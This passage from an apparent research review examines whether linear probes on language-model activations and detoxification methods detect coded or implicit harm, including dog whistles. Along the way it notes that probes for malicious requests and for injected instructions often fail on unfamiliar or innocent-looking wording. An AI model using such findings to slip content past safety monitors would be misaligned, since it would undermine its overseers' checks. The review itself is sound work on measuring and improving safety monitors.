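An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a model writes 100 replies, of which 20 are harmful in plain words, 10 are harmful in coded language and 70 are harmless. The classifier labels the coded replies harmless, but informed judges label them harmful. One probe detects only plain harm, so it ranks the 20 plainly harmful replies at the top and mixes the coded ones randomly among the harmless. A second probe ranks all 30 harmful replies above the harmless ones, with the 30 in random order.

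| | AUC by the classifier's labels | AUC by the judges' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that recognises only plain harm | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Probe that recognises plain and coded harm | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The probe that is worse at detecting coded harm matches the classifier's labels perfectly, while the better probe departs from them slightly. A researcher who used those labels to choose between layers, as Wehner and Fritz did, would choose the worse probe's layer. An AUC of 0.992 in their experiment therefore means that a probe ranked replies almost exactly as the text classifier had labelled them.

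The probe does not necessarily copy every mistake in its labels. A linear probe is too simple to memorise many exceptions, and if coded insults are rare among its 500 examples, a few wrong labels will hardly change it. It could then still score a coded insult as toxic. Checking this would require labels from people who know the code, and the experiment had none. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a convenient first test because it is easy to detect in the text. They are more interested in behaviour such as deception, which may not be detectable from text alone.

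### Finding toxic directions by deleting words

Methods that try to remove toxicity from a model's activations also depend on a text classifier. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods because they trace toxicity to single words, when it often depends on context. Their own method scores whole continuations but then goes back to single tokens.

First, the model continues 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and a toxicity classifier scores each continuation. A program then deletes or masks the tokens one at a time and rescores what is left. It labels token t of continuation y as toxic if

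s(y) − s(y without t) ≥ δ,

where δ is a fixed threshold. A score can't go below 0, so the drop can never be larger than s(y). A coded insult that scores less than δ to begin with therefore contributes no toxic tokens at all. Nor does the method suit harm that depends on a whole sentence. In "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", no single word is abusive, and deleting one may hardly change the score.

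For each toxic token, Singh and colleagues calculate which change in the model's last-layer activations h would most increase the token's probability. If the output layer multiplies h by a matrix with one row W_v for each token v in the vocabulary, this gradient is

∇ₕ log p(t) = W_t − Σ_v p(v) W_v,

the row for the toxic token minus the average row, weighted by probability. The directions are thus built from the output vectors of particular words. The method keeps the few directions that account for most of these gradients, which together form a "toxicity subspace", and subtracts part of each activation's component in that subspace as the model writes.

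This reduced Mistral-7B's average toxicity score from 50 to 31 per cent on the hardest openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with a moderate loss of fluency. It made almost no difference to GPT-2 Medium. Detoxify, itself a text classifier, produced these scores.

One of the paper's examples shows why that is a problem. Given the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the untreated model completed the idiom with a swear word, and its continuation scored 0.93. The treated model wrote "of it" and went on to complain about experts, which scored 0.0006. But "full of it" is a euphemism that makes the same accusation. This example does little harm, and it doesn't show how often such substitutions happen. Singh and colleagues present such continuations as inoffensive and appropriate to the meaning, and leave subtle and culturally dependent harm to future work.

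### What changes inside a detoxified model

If preference training removed the parts of a model that represent abuse, coded abuse might disappear too. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined this neuron by neuron in four models. In most layers of a language model there is a block of neurons that each add something to the activations. Neuron i adds mᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a fixed vector and mᵢ measures how active the neuron is. If w is the direction of a toxicity probe, the neuron's contribution to toxicity is

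mᵢvᵢ · w / ‖w‖.

Earlier work had suggested that DPO mainly reduces the activity of a few "toxic neurons", whose vectors point in the toxic direction. To test this, Yang and colleagues set chosen neurons in the original models to their average activity after DPO, leaving the rest unchanged. The table gives the average Detoxify score of the models' continuations.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
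|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original, with the 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original, with four groups of neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from very small shifts throughout the model. The neurons' vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before and after DPO. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. The four groups in the last row are the neurons that contributed less, sorted by whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups reproduced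 most or all of DPO's effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only superficially hides a model's ability to write abuse, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the model could bring it back. They didn't test such disturbances, so their experiments support the first claim better than the second. A detoxified model still has nearly all of its original mechanisms, so it is an open question whether it could express an insult in milder words.

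We can't tell from the study whether probes can detect coded harm, because its toxic direction seems to represent mainly bad language. The probes were trained on about 560,000 human-labelled Jigsaw comments and classified over 91 per cent of new ones correctly. Yang and colleagues checked which words each direction makes more likely, and most were swear words. They also replaced the probe with a direction calculated from just ten words, five of them offensive and the others "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Shifting the neurons' activity slightly according to this direction reduced the Detoxify scores about as much as DPO did, but also made the text somewhat worse. A direction that separates offensive words from friendly ones is apparently enough to do well on Detoxify.

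Training a probe on human labels doesn't guarantee that it will detect coded harm. If most of the abuse in the training comments is plain, the probe can succeed by detecting plain abuse. Yang and colleagues' probe may also have depended on vocabulary partly because it used the last layer, where the activations determine the next word. A probe on an earlier layer might depend less on vocabulary.

### Probes tested on implicit hate and dog whistles

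Simple classifiers can detect implicit hate from a model's representations if they are trained on examples of it. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested linear probes on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. On ToxiGen, a probe on NV-Embed's vectors had an F1 about 3 points higher than a fully retrained E5, another embedding model, and 2 points lower than a retrained NV-Embed. The probe and the retrained E5 were about equal on the Latent Hatred tweets, and the retrained E5 did better on two other datasets.

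These probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, so they may have relied on its peculiarities. In ToxiGen, for instance, GPT-3 wrote the toxic and harmless statements in response to different prompts, so the two sets may differ in style.

*HatePrototypes* comes closer to testing whether a representation of open hate also covers implicit hate. Its classifier is even simpler than a linear probe. It compares a text's activations with the average activations for hateful and for harmless examples. Fifty examples of each kind worked nearly as well as 500. The table shows F1 scores on the Latent Hatred tweets for two small models, calculated from the paper's results. HateXplain is a collection of openly hateful and offensive posts.

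| Model trained on | Averages taken from | BERT | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Not used | 58 | 61 |
| HateXplain | Latent Hatred | 61 | 67 |
| Latent Hatred | Not used | 74 | 76 |

Models trained on open hate did poorly on implicit hate, as the first row shows. Their activations contained somewhat more information than their verdicts used, but extracting it required examples of implicit hate. *HatePrototypes* also reports that models trained on implicit hate worked well with averages from openly hateful posts. In every successful case, the classifier had learned from implicit hate at some stage.

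The paper also found that implicit hate took more layers to recognise. In the 12-layer OPT model, most posts in one implicit dataset could not be classified with confidence before the ninth layer, whereas many HateXplain posts could. A layer chosen because it works well for plain abuse may therefore be too early for coded abuse.

Information about how writers encode hate can make a model's representations more useful for detecting it. In *Cracking the Code*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) defined six encoding strategies and supplied them to language models as the models turned texts into vectors. This improved detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English.

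There is very little evidence on dog whistles. Hertzberg et al. (2022), in *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, used a survey in which Swedes replaced dog whistles with other words, which showed how each person had understood them. When a dog whistle was harder to annotate, its replacements were also harder to separate in the model's vector space. This suggests that the model's representations distinguish the two readings when people state them, but it doesn't show that they do so in a sentence where the dog whistle itself appears.

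### Familiar wording and harmless twins

Probes for other kinds of harm often fail on new wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined probes that detect malicious requests to a chatbot, such as requests for help with a crime. The probes were at least 98 per cent accurate on requests from the same datasets as their training examples. On two unseen datasets of malicious requests, they caught at most 43 per cent, and in several cases almost none. The paper reports accuracy at a fixed threshold rather than AUC, so some of this drop may come from the threshold. A probe can still rank new texts fairly well when it scores them all lower.

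Further tests suggest that the probes relied heavily on the way malicious requests are phrased. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on data like their training data. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make each malicious request harmless while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these requests as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

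A toxicity probe with the same weakness would do badly on coded harm, where the wording is unfamiliar or looks innocent. But probes don't always depend on surface wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise which capabilities a query would require, and tested them on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes were right about 79 per cent of the time on the feature the wording was meant to disguise, compared with about 62 per cent for classifiers that used only the text. Required capabilities are very different from harm, so this shows only that probes can sometimes do better than text-based methods when wording is misleading.

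### Testing transfer from plain to coded harm

The most informative test would train a probe only on plain text and see whether it recognises harm in code. No study seems to have done this for toxicity. It could proceed as follows:

1. People label plain texts as harmful or harmless. Both kinds mention the same groups, so that the probe can't succeed by reacting to a group's name, and neither contains any codes.
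2. The researcher trains the probe on these texts and fixes its layer and threshold.
3. The probe scores coded harmful texts and their harmless twins, which use the same expressions in their ordinary senses or the same odd spellings in friendly remarks. Judges who know the codes supply the labels.
4. The researcher asks the model separately what each code means.

The test uses the same texts as the four-cell design described earlier but scores them with the probe instead of the toxicity scorer. The harmless twins again show whether the scores depend on a text's meaning or only on its form.

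Checking the model's knowledge in the fourth step makes a failure easier to interpret. If the model has never learned a code, no probe can find its meaning in the activations, so the failure isn't evidence of how well probes work. The check needs several differently worded questions because the answer can depend on the prompt, as it did with GPT-3. Kruk and colleagues tried five definitions of "dog whistle" and three questions before settling on a prompt.

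| | The model can explain the code | The model can't explain the code |
|---|---|---|
| The probe separates coded harm from its twins | Good evidence that it detects the coded meaning | It probably relies on some other difference between the texts |
| The probe doesn't separate them | The meaning was not active, or lies in another direction | No conclusion about probes |

The researcher could distinguish the two explanations in the lower left cell by training a second probe on coded examples. The test must use different codes, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising the training codes. If the probe succeeds, the model represents the coded meanings, but in a different direction from plainly stated harm.

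Three comparisons would show whether the probe adds anything: a word-counting classifier, a text classifier trained on the same plain examples, and the model's answer when asked whether each text is harmful. If the model answers correctly, there is little reason to probe it, except that a probe takes less compute.

Listing possible explanations of a probe's output in advance, then scoring how well each one accounts for it, could help to explain what a successful probe detects. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) proposes this check for probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in material an AI system reads. For toxicity, the list might include "contains a swear word", "names a minority" and "demeans a group".

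With 100 coded harmful texts and 100 twins, an AUC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about 0.07. The true uncertainty would be greater if the texts used only a few codes, because a probe that detects one use of a code will probably detect others.

A probe, like a text classifier, gives identical posts by different writers the same score if the model receives only the post, because the activations depend only on the model's input. Researchers could add the speaker, the forum and the earlier conversation to that input and test whether the probe then separates coded from ordinary uses of the same sentence.
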